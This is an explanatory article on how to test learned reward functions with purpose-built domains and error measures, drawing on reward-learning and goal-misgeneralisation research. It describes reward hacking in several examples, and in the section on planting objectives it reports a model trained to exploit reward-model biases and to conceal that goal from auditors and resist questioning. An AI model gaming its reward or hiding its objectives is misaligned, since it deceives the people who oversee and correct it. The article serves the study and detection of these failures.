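# Testing learned reward functions on behaviour that is neither optimal nor expected

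## Why a learned reward must be tested on behaviour that is neither optimal nor expected

A reward function scores what an agent does, giving high numbers to behaviour somebody wants and low numbers to behaviour they don't. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, needs one. The function is easy to write for the game of Go, since everybody agrees on what counts as a win. It is very hard to write for answering a question helpfully or driving without frightening the passengers, so engineers usually fit a function to human judgements and train the agent on the result.

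A learned reward function can be right about the best behaviour and the behaviour people had in mind when they gave their judgements, and still be wrong about almost everything else the agent might do. Ordinary tests tend to miss these errors. To find them, a tester has to produce the other behaviour on purpose and check the rewards it gets.

### Policies, returns and learned rewards

At each step an agent is in some *state*, takes an *action* and arrives in a new state. Its *policy* is its way of choosing: a probability for every action in every state. A run of states and actions is a *trajectory*, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it,

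$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $R$ is the reward for one step and the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The *true reward* expresses what the person wants. In experiments, the researcher writes it down and hides it from the learner, but in ordinary use it isn't written down. A *learned reward* is a function fitted to human feedback or demonstrations and meant to reproduce the true reward. If it is a neural network, it is called a *reward model*. The *optimal policy* is the way of acting that earns the most true reward on average.

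Inverse reinforcement learning learns a reward from demonstrations. A person drives a car or steers a robot, and an algorithm searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal or close to it. The method suits tasks that people can do easily but find hard to describe.

The other common source is pairwise comparison. A person watches two short clips of behaviour, A and B, and picks the better one. To turn such choices into numbers, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. In the form that McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, use for simulated agents, the probability that the person prefers A is

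$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}},$$

where $R(A)$ is the sum of the rewards in clip A. Only the difference between the sums matters. If A is worth 6 and B is worth 4, the model predicts that the person picks A about 88% of the time; if both are worth the same, it predicts a coin toss. Training adjusts the network until the choices people really made come out as probable as possible. In the usual procedure this runs in a loop: the agent acts, people compare clips of what it did, the network fits the new comparisons, and the agent trains some more on the updated reward.

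Reward models for language models work the same way, with a prompt $x$ and two responses in place of the clips. The formula in RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of an online course on learning from human feedback, is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is a single score for the whole response. Developers then train the language model to raise that score, or sample several responses and keep the one that scores highest.

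### Four routes through a house

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal on the far side of a house. The true reward is 10 for reaching the goal, minus 1 for every step it walks and minus 8 if it breaks a vase. The learned reward has the goal and the steps right but lacks the vase term. There is no discounting. The robot has four options:

| Behaviour | Steps | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
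| Corridor (optimal) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Long way round (anticipated) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Through the display room, breaking the vase | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The long way round is the *anticipated policy*, the behaviour the person expects from the robot, perhaps because they would walk that way themselves. The door to the display room stayed locked throughout training, so no demonstration or clip showed a route through it.

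A tester who checks only the corridor and the long way round finds no error in the learned reward, because it gives both routes their exact true returns and so ranks them correctly. Once somebody unlocks the door, the policy that is optimal under the learned reward goes through the display room. Its learned return is 8, but its true return is 0, no better than standing still. The *regret*, meaning the true reward lost by following this policy instead of the truly optimal one, is 6 − 0 = 6.

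### Many rewards fit the same data

More data from the same house would not have helped. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible even after infinitely many observations. If the demonstrator follows an optimal policy, the reward in states the demonstrator never visits can take almost any value, as long as it does not make leaving the visited region attractive, because then an optimal demonstrator would have left. Comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model do not constrain the reward for steps that could not happen in training. With the door locked, a vase term of −8, 0 or +50 fits every comparison equally well, and which one the network learns depends on its design and its random starting weights.

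The same problem arises when a person writes the reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe an engineer who expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt paths, so she leaves lava out of its reward. A reward with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour in training. They argue that an agent should treat the engineer's reward and any other that would have led to similar training behaviour as equally likely.

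Sometimes the case that would distinguish two rewards is simply rare. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses the trolley problem, where a driver can divert a train from one track to another. A reward that counts only the number of people harmed and a reward that forbids actively harming anyone agree whenever one track is empty or the train is already on the track with fewer people. They disagree when there are people on both tracks and more of them are on the current one. Even a thousand labels from everyday traffic, without such a case, would fit both rewards equally well.

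A learned reward can be ambiguous even where the data are thorough. For example, a learned reward might equal the true reward in the house plus 2 on every tick, whether or not the robot moves. If people compare only clips of equal length, the extra reward raises both clips' totals by the same amount, so the predicted preferences do not change. But the robot can now collect 2 per tick indefinitely by standing still, so never reaching the goal earns more than any route in the table. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves more generally that, in tasks that end on success or failure, two rewards that differ by a constant can have different optimal policies but identical preference probabilities. In theory, comparing clips of different lengths removes this particular ambiguity.

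Reward models for language models can predict human preferences equally well and still disagree about which response is best. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, with five seeds for the initial training on general text and five for the later training on preferences. On new comparisons of chatbot helpfulness, the models with 770 million parameters averaged 68.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Yet when two models with different initial seeds each picked the best of 16 responses to a prompt, they picked different ones more than half the time. The disagreement grew as training a language model on one of the reward models moved its responses further from the original data.

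The narrower test can be enough if the only aim is to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the reward was learned, because Skalse and colleagues show that most of this ambiguity is then harmless. If the door always stays locked, the missing vase term makes no difference. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the learned and true rewards differ only on outputs that the starting policy hardly ever produces, training on either one leads to nearly the same policy. But this guarantee weakens as training continues, because the outputs must be exponentially rarer the longer training runs. Skalse and colleagues also prove that where actions have different consequences than they did in training, a learned reward that depends on the resulting state can take essentially any value. Whether the wider test is worthwhile therefore depends on how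 likely the agent is to meet a change such as an unlocked door. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a 2024 talk on her safety work at Google DeepMind, Dragan lists a longer time horizon, new states, new possible actions and new information as ordinary ways for this to happen.

### What people expect to see

Agreement on the anticipated policy is also weak evidence because the same expectations shape both the feedback and the tests. Any behaviour a person failed to imagine is therefore missing from both.

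Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) formalize this in *Expectation Alignment*. In their account, a person accepts a reward function if every policy they believe the agent might choose would satisfy their expectations in the world as they picture it. The reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the real world violates at least one of those expectations. People may also leave out anything they think is impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. Similarly, someone who believes a locked door keeps the robot out of the display room has no reason to mention the vase.

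Mechergui and Sreedharan question whether a single true reward always exists. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe outcome and the other to an unsafe one, but the person has mixed them up. Any reward that looks right to this person sends the agent to the unsafe outcome. The house example doesn't have this problem, because the person there knows what a broken vase is worth and just never thought about the door.

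There is fairly thin evidence that people's expectations of an agent change the labels they give. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants compared 15 pairs of simulated driving clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and each pair had a faster and a more cautious car. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well and another had watched it drift across lanes and crash. As one would expect, the group that had seen the crashes leaned more towards the cautious clips (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that had seen no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

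A labeller's mistaken belief about what an agent can do can make the trained agent perform worse. In one simulation, an artificial labeller judged trajectories on a small grid with cliffs. When the agent could execute its moves perfectly and the labeller knew it, the trained agent earned an average return of 7.92. When the labeller wrongly expected a very clumsy agent, the return fell to 3.47, even though the true reward and the agent's abilities were the same.

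### Three kinds of behaviour outside both policies

Errors on other behaviour do different kinds of damage, and a tester needs different examples to find them.

The display room represents behaviour that the learned reward scores too high. In *reward hacking*, an agent exploits such behaviour to raise the learned reward while the true reward falls or stays low. A bad feature may never have come up in training, as with the vase. Dragan describes a subtler case, in which a feature is good in small amounts. If people like a few emojis in an answer, a reward model may learn that emojis are good, and a language model trained heavily on that score puts them everywhere. She suspects the same could happen with persuasion, where a little helps a student but a lot is manipulation. In both cases the training data can be accurate and still contain nothing about the harmful range.

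A learned reward can also score good behaviour too low. Suppose it scored the vase correctly but wrongly took 3 points off the corridor, say because the corridor is dark. The corridor would then be worth 3 and the long way round 4, so the robot would take the long way, with a regret of 2. This error is easy to overlook because no accident happens. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) reports a clear case in a widely used reward model. The prompt asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, got −19.3, while Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8. Novak Djokovic, an equally correct answer, got −1.3. The best reward models agree with human labels 94% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, and 84% of the time on its harder successor. But those tests mostly assume that one response is better than the rest,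 so they do little to check whether a model gives equally good answers the same score.

A learned reward should also be tested on mediocre behaviour. No finished agent should behave this way, but an agent that starts from scratch does little else, and it needs a learned reward that scores slightly better attempts above poor ones. Suppose the door is locked again and the learned reward wrongly gives 5 for standing still. The corridor, at 6, is still the best policy under the learned reward, so the regret is zero. But a new agent that moves at random mostly loses points for its steps, discovers that standing still earns 5, and may take a very long time to leave. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the failures they saw when they retrained agents on finished rewards had a similar cause, with the data containing plenty of good behaviour but little of the mediocre behaviour that agents go through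 while learning.

The reward for mediocre behaviour doesn't always have to be exact. Shang and colleagues prove that, under common training methods, a policy can stall around a mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time if that output starts out more probable than the best one. A learned reward that scores the mediocre output lower than it deserves can then speed up learning. In the house example, scoring the long way round 0 instead of 4 might push a new robot on towards the corridor. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt, though their experiments with real language models are broadly consistent with it. An error on mediocre behaviour is therefore a reason for a tester to look at how the new agent will start and learn, but not necessarily a fault.

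### Where the practice comes from

This kind of testing grew out of several lines of work rather than a single paper, and for a long time those lines had fairly little to do with one another.

The oldest line of work is the theory of ambiguity. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) still calls this ambiguity the primary obstacle to wider uses of learned rewards. This line of work also includes research on distance measures between reward functions.

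Research on reward design approached the problem from the engineer's perspective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated a written reward only as evidence of what its designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) then let the learner choose which questions to ask the designer. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes environments to the designer, often edge cases that look easy but trigger bad behaviour. By then, Reddy and colleagues had begun to compose hypothetical behaviours for a person to label.

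*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents on nine faulty rewards across four environments and scored them by the true reward. Researchers had written those faults in by hand. McKinney and colleagues applied the same check to rewards that a network had learned from comparisons, where nobody knows the fault in advance.

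## Building a test domain

A *test domain* is an environment, or a set of prompts and responses, that a researcher builds to show where the learned and true rewards differ. The house is a small example. Its designer knows the true penalty for breaking a vase, keeps the door locked during training and unlocks it for the test. Most published domains are not much bigger. Researchers like grids, mazes and simple video games because they can work out the best behaviour in them, and a small world leaves fewer other explanations for a bad result.

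### A true reward that the learner never sees

The designer first writes down the true reward, because without it nobody can measure how much an agent loses by following a different one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each environment two functions. The agent trains on a visible reward, while a hidden *performance function* measures what the designers want. Where the two differ, the environment simulates a reward with a mistake in it.

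In the boat race from "AI Safety Gridworlds", the agent should sail clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. The performance function counts net clockwise movement. The agent can earn as much visible reward by stepping back and forth on one arrow tile as by sailing, without completing a lap. Another environment puts a box between the agent and its goal. The visible reward is 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step. The performance function also subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, because the agent can't undo that.

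The true reward has to measure success at the task as well as damage. If the performance function measured only damage, an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score. In these gridworlds, such an agent is safe, but it can still score lower than one that reaches the goal carelessly.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on the environments. Both learned to earn plenty of visible reward, and both did badly on the performance function where it differed from that reward. Leike and colleagues grant that this test is unfair to the agent, which never sees the performance function, but they expect the same situation in real applications. The unfairness is useful for testing a reward, because if the agent earned nearly all the visible reward available, its poor performance must come from the reward and not from poor learning.

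A learned reward complicates this a little, because the learner needs some information about the true one. Designers usually generate feedback from the true reward without showing the learner the function itself. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a suite of small tasks for algorithms that learn from people, uses the true reward to answer comparisons and takes its demonstrations from an optimal policy. Such feedback contains no human error, which makes a fault easier to trace. It also lacks people's mistaken expectations, so a designer who cares about those has to simulate them, as Dandekar and colleagues did with their labeller on the cliff grid.

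### Features that agree in training and separate in the test

The designer then picks two features of the world that occur together in training, so that a reward based on either one fits the data. In the test, the features occur separately. A simpler variant leaves a feature out of training.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did both in Lavaland, a grid version of their story about the engineer who forgot lava. In one version, the training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covers 5% of the test map. In another, the robot has two terrain sensors. They always agree in training, but in the test one sensor classifies some cells as grass while the other classifies them as the target.

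Both versions give the robot a label for each type of terrain, which is unrealistic. A harder version gives it 50 raw numbers per cell instead. The designer fits a reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrain, with +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Lava is not among these examples, so its score is whatever the fitted function happens to produce, much as with a neural network given an unfamiliar input.

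Their proposed robot treats the designer's reward weights $\tilde w$ as evidence about the true weights $w^*$. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write down weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment $\tilde M$:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right).$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ adds up the features along a trajectory $\xi$, the average runs over the trajectories that $\tilde w$ produces in training, and $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at the job. Working backwards from $\tilde w$ gives a range of possible true rewards. They roughly agree about grass, but the weight on lava could be almost anything. The robot draws a sample of these rewards, $w_1, w_2, \dots$, and plans for the worst one at every step:

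$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\sum_{s\in\xi}\min_i w_i^{\top}\phi(s).$$

At least one sampled reward usually gives lava a very low score, so the robot goes around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted the runs in which a robot touched lava. A robot with the cautious planner touched it much less often than one that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when the designer based the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

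The cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. If every surprise in a test domain is bad, a robot can succeed by avoiding everything new. A fair domain therefore also needs some harmless or valuable novelty.

CoinRun is the best-known domain in which two features coincide, in this case the coin and the end of the level. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced this simple platform game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and earns its only reward from a coin at the far right. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.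 This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but pursues a different goal from the one it trained on.

The reward in CoinRun was correct, so the fault lay in the agent's policy and not in a learned reward. But the same ambiguity would affect a reward model trained only on these levels, which could just as well learn to reward reaching the right-hand wall as reaching the coin.

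Langosco and colleagues also found that moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels cut the failures to roughly a third on their chart, and moving it more often helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues similarly found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere. But these rates don't carry over to other domains. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze with cheese near the upper right corner, the agents kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

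This helps anyone repairing a reward, since a few well-chosen examples may be enough. But it also means that a learned reward may pass the test because even a small share of the training data happens to separate the two features. Test designers should count those examples and report the number.

The features don't have to coincide perfectly. In Keys and Chests, another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels have twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key is sensible. Test levels have twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys are useless. The agent still detours to collect every key before opening the last chest.

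### Making the revealing behaviour possible

A test can only detect behaviour that its domain makes possible. For example, it can only catch an agent walking through the display room if the door is open. In PointMaze, a small maze for comparing rewards, a wall changes position between training and test. The navigation task that Reddy and colleagues built contains a trap for the agent to avoid.

Sometimes the designer has to add an option that no normal version of the task would have. The CoinRun agents might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Both goals lead to the same place in an ordinary level, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. Agents reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. Yet the critic, the part of the agent's network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The permeable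 wall was the only way to see that the policy and the critic had apparently learned different wrong goals.

The behaviour also has to be easy enough to find. In DERAIL's Branching task, the agent chooses between two options ten times, and a single mistake leads to a dead end without reward. A random agent reaches the end without a mistake once in 1,024 attempts. An algorithm that learned from comparisons did worse here than the ones that learned from demonstrations, probably because it had to find the right path by chance before that path could be compared with others. A learned reward with a loophole at the end of such a path could pass the test simply because no agent got there. One way to check for this is to write the suspected fault into a reward by hand, train an agent on it and see whether the agent finds the loophole.

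### Rewards that treat means as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes environments in which a very small error in the reward can do great damage. It studies rewards that give credit for a step towards a goal as if the step were valuable in itself.

Human judgements can lead a learner to make this mistake. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. If two clips stop short of the treasure, people will tend to prefer the one in which the robot gets closer. The standard preference model adds up only the rewards inside each clip, so the learner can fit this preference only by giving the squares near the treasure their own reward.

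Marklund and colleagues analyse an example with three states. The agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, reaches a goal with a large reward $M$ and then returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state. Suppose $M$ is 20 and the wait lasts 98 steps on average. A full round then takes 100 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

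Suppose the learned reward is right everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it is +1 instead of −1. A full round earns 21 in learned reward, or 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The optimal policy under the learned reward is therefore to go to the intermediate state, one step short of the goal, and stay there.

To make this general, Marklund and colleagues use the *value* of a state, meaning how much reward an optimal agent can expect from there onwards, compared with its long-run average. They consider learned rewards of the form

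$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*,$$

up to a change of scale and an added constant, where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value and $\beta$ is the degree of confusion between the two. They prove that for any fixed $\beta$ above zero, however small, the policy that is optimal under $\hat r$ gets the worst possible result once $M$ is large enough and the wait is long enough.

They also show how the confusion can arise from ordinary training. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and consider where each step leads, while the learner assumes they consider only the immediate reward. Even with unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the value plus a constant, so $\beta$ is 1.

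Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions behind the problem:

- Some states have a high reward but are hard to revisit.
- Some states have a low reward but a high value, and the agent can easily revisit them or stay there.

A designer can build both into a domain by ending the episode when the agent reaches the goal and giving it somewhere to linger just before that. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge happens to have this structure. The agent has to use a ladder to get a key, and the game ends when the agent completes the level. In a 2018 experiment, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely.

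The theorem about small errors covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to later work and expect real learned rewards to rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. The two conditions are a good guide to where this error would cause harm, but they don't guarantee that a given learned reward has it.

### Reference policies

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what other policies would get. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that just moved right, sometimes jumping or ducking, got the coin 55.50% of the time. The 3.63-point difference could easily come from the agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from looking for coins. The researchers also watched the agent play, and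 in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

The baseline also changes how other results look. The paper's own method, which asks a person to choose between two candidate rewards, got the coin in 71.70% of levels, a moderate improvement on the standard agent's 59.13%. Measured from the baseline, the method gains 16.20 points and the standard agent gains 3.63. The method's algorithm is proprietary, but other testers can reuse the baseline.

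DERAIL uses two references and puts every result on a common scale,

$$\text{score}=\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{random}})}{J(\pi_{\text{optimal}})-J(\pi_{\text{random}})},$$

where $J$ is the average true return of a policy. A random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1. Scores below 0 are possible and informative, because an agent that does worse than chance has probably learned something systematic and wrong.

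It also helps to include a policy that is optimal under the suspected wrong reward. In the house, this policy takes the route through the display room and has a true return of 0. Standing still also has a true return of 0, so the designer should record what the agent did as well as its return.

### Poor skills or the wrong goal

An agent may have a low true return because it is bad at the task or because it is good at a different one. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted two outcomes in CoinRun. They called it a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralisation if it reached the end of the level without the coin. The slides for their conference talk include a pure capability failure, which they produced by changing the contrast of the images the agent received.

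To test a learned reward, the tester can compare the agent's learned and true returns, which helps show whether a failure comes from the reward or the agent. If the learned return is high and the true return is low, the agent has successfully optimized a bad reward. If both are low, the agent is at least part of the problem, and the tester has not yet learned much about the reward.

There is also a formal way to decide whether behaviour is directed at a goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$. Under one, it comes from an agent pursuing some reward $R$. Under the other, it comes from a *device* $d$, which reacts to its surroundings in a fixed way without any goal. Each explanation averages over many possibilities, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

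$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

If the true return is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger, the policy is competently pursuing the wrong goal. In a test on a 20-by-20 grid with artificial trajectories, the probability of an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that went straight to where the goal used to be. It was about 0.07 for a policy that could follow only one route and otherwise moved at random. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so most testers will have to rely on simpler counts like those in CoinRun.

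Freire and colleagues avoid much of the problem by giving each DERAIL task only one difficulty. Some of the tasks are:

| Task | Set-up | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | A short cut leads to the goal or to a reward of −100, with equal chances | Treating luck as something the agent controls |
| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, and the agent can end the episode | A bias towards long or short episodes |
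| NoisyObs | Two useful coordinates come with 20 random numbers | Fitting noise |
| InitShift | The learner starts on a branch that the demonstrator never visited | Dependence on the demonstrator's starting point |

The EarlyTerm pair shows why the details of a domain matter. Many programs wrongly treat the end of an episode as worth zero. The agent then prolongs the episode if the learned reward is positive and ends it as soon as possible if the reward is negative. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of the same imitation algorithm, GAIL. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. Testing on only one of these tasks could have made a broken program appear to work. The same could happen in any domain where episodes vary in length, including the house.

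Such isolated tasks are less realistic. Freire and colleagues compare their tasks to the unit tests programmers run on single pieces of code, and intend them to complement larger benchmarks.

### Planting an objective in a language model

Researchers can train a language model to pursue an objective they chose, then see whether other people can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this at Anthropic in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The experimenters hide the objective from the human auditors because the experiment tests the auditors' methods. A related test plants biases in the reward model instead.

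The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate or marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They then trained a model on made-up articles, memos and abstracts describing all 52 errors. Next, they trained it to exploit 47 of them, removing any examples in which the other five could have come up.

The five held-out errors serve the same purpose as the moved coin. A model that had merely picked up 47 habits and a model that aims for whatever reward models score highly would behave alike on the 47 errors but differ on the other five. After training, the model exploited the held-out errors much more often than before. It also exploited new errors that it had only read about in the prompt, more readily than it catered to the supposed preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. These effects were much weaker when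 the made-up documents were left out of training. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that the model had learned the general objective. Marks and colleagues also trained it to conceal this objective under questioning.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fastest needed one researcher and 90 minutes, while the other two took 10 and 31 researcher-hours. The fourth team could only send the model prompts. It spent more than 70 researcher-hours, did not find the objective and identified fewer than 15% of the related behaviours.

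The fourth team served as a reference, since its failure showed that simply questioning the model did not reveal the secret. Marks and colleagues had also checked that the task was possible. The model could list all 52 errors when asked directly about the fictional Oxford study behind them.

The three successes are less impressive than they look, because each team succeeded by finding the made-up documents. These were only 0.01% of the pretraining data the teams received, but they stated the key facts outright. A model that learned a bad objective by accident would probably not come with such documents. One team also got a lead from a fictional name that recurred in the generated text. There were only four teams, and they differed in size and background, so we can't tell much from the hours they spent about which auditing method is best.

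In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version based on Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. They reused the documents but replaced the reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses. Like the original, their model exploited five held-out errors more often after training. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring responses generalised less well, so the training method affects whether a model adopts a planted objective.

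The replication was harder to interrogate than the original model. Marks and colleagues got the original to reveal reward-model errors by having it write the user's next message, which worked in 1.2% of attempts, or continue a third-person description of the assistant, which worked in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the new model after Sheshadri and colleagues trained it to resist questioning. They did not run another game with human teams, so nobody knows how long auditors would need to succeed with the new model.

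### Domains that are too easy

A domain can have a hidden true reward and well-separated features and still fail to distinguish good methods from bad ones. This problem arose in 2020 in research on extracting preferences from trained agents.

The test domain began with *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020), which investigated whether an agent's neural network comes to represent what a nearby person wants. In the paper's gridworld, the agent earns reward by collecting apples. If it takes too many, a simulated human gets angry and starts taking them back. The agent can scare the human off with an electric fence, but using it reduces the agent's reward, so the agent does best if it can tell when the human is about to lose patience.

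Wichers trained two classifiers to predict whether the human was satisfied, one from the agent's internal activity and the other from the raw state of the environment. The first reached an AUC of 0.93 and the second reached 0.8. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5.

Wichers and three others then tried more techniques on the gridworld and on a scenario from the video game Doom, with only 50 labelled examples for training. In the gridworld, fine-tuning the agent's network still beat a classifier whose only input was the environment. In Doom, a monster stood in for the human, and the classifiers had to predict whether it was attacking the agent or another character. None of the techniques that used the agent's network beat the ordinary classifier there, and the team gave up on the idea.

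The team chose its preferences mostly by intuition. One member later agreed that the gridworld preference was probably too easy to infer from the environment, that other preferences would be too hard for any method to infer, and that the useful ones lay somewhere in between.

The Doom result is therefore hard to interpret. The screen may already have made it obvious whom the monster was attacking, the agent may never have learned to tell, or the idea may not work outside a small grid. A short pilot could have narrowed this down. If the ordinary classifier does well with thousands of labels but poorly with 50, the preference is learnable and a better method could show an advantage. If it already does well with 50, the designer needs a harder preference.

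CoinRun has a milder version of the same weakness. A policy that ignores the coin still gets it more than half the time, which leaves less than half the scale for telling agents apart. Placing the coin well away from the route to the exit should increase that range. Leike and colleagues made their gridworlds easy on purpose and describe them as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that fails there is unlikely to behave safely in more complicated environments, while one that passes still needs testing in a harder domain.

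## Measuring how far a learned reward is from the true one

In a test domain the experimenter knows the true reward, but subtracting it from the learned one is a poor way to measure the error. Doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing behaviour. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also point out in *STARC* that a very small reward and its negative are almost equal numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders. Useful measures are therefore based on how the two rewards rank behaviour, how their values correlate, or how much an agent loses by following the learned reward instead of the true one.

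### Held-out comparisons

The easiest measure to compute is accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines as agreement with the true reward about which of two outputs is better. In the house with the locked door, three behaviours are possible, and the learned reward ranks all three pairs correctly. Unlocking the door adds a fourth behaviour, the route through the display room, which brings the number of pairs to six. One pair is a tie, because breaking the vase and standing still both have a true return of 0. The learned reward ranks three of the other five correctly, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 60%.

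A reward model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well an agent will perform after training on it. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters had similar accuracy on human preferences, but the larger one trained clearly better language models. *ResponseRank* (2025), however, found that more accurate reward models generally led to better policies in simulated control tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that a benchmark measures accuracy on pairs from a fixed set of responses, while a language model in training produces new ones, and accuracy on the benchmark may not predict accuracy on the new responses.

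Outside experiments there is usually no true reward to compare with, only people's rankings. For this case Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient,

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ count the pairs on which the person and the reward agree and disagree, $X_0$ counts ties in the reward's ranking only and $Y_0$ ties in the person's only. It runs from −1 to 1. A person who ranked the four routes by their true returns would give $P=3$, $Q=2$, $X_0=0$ and $Y_0=1$, so the coefficient would be about 0.18. In a study with 11 practitioners, seeing the coefficient raised the rate at which they picked a reward that trained a good policy by 41%. That is encouraging, although the study was small and used a single toy task.

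### Correlated returns

Rankings ignore the size of an error. Correlation takes it into account, and Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, turn it into a distance:

$$D_\rho(X,Y)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho(X,Y)}{2}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. The distance between two quantities is 0 if they are perfectly positively correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated. Multiplying either quantity by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the distance.

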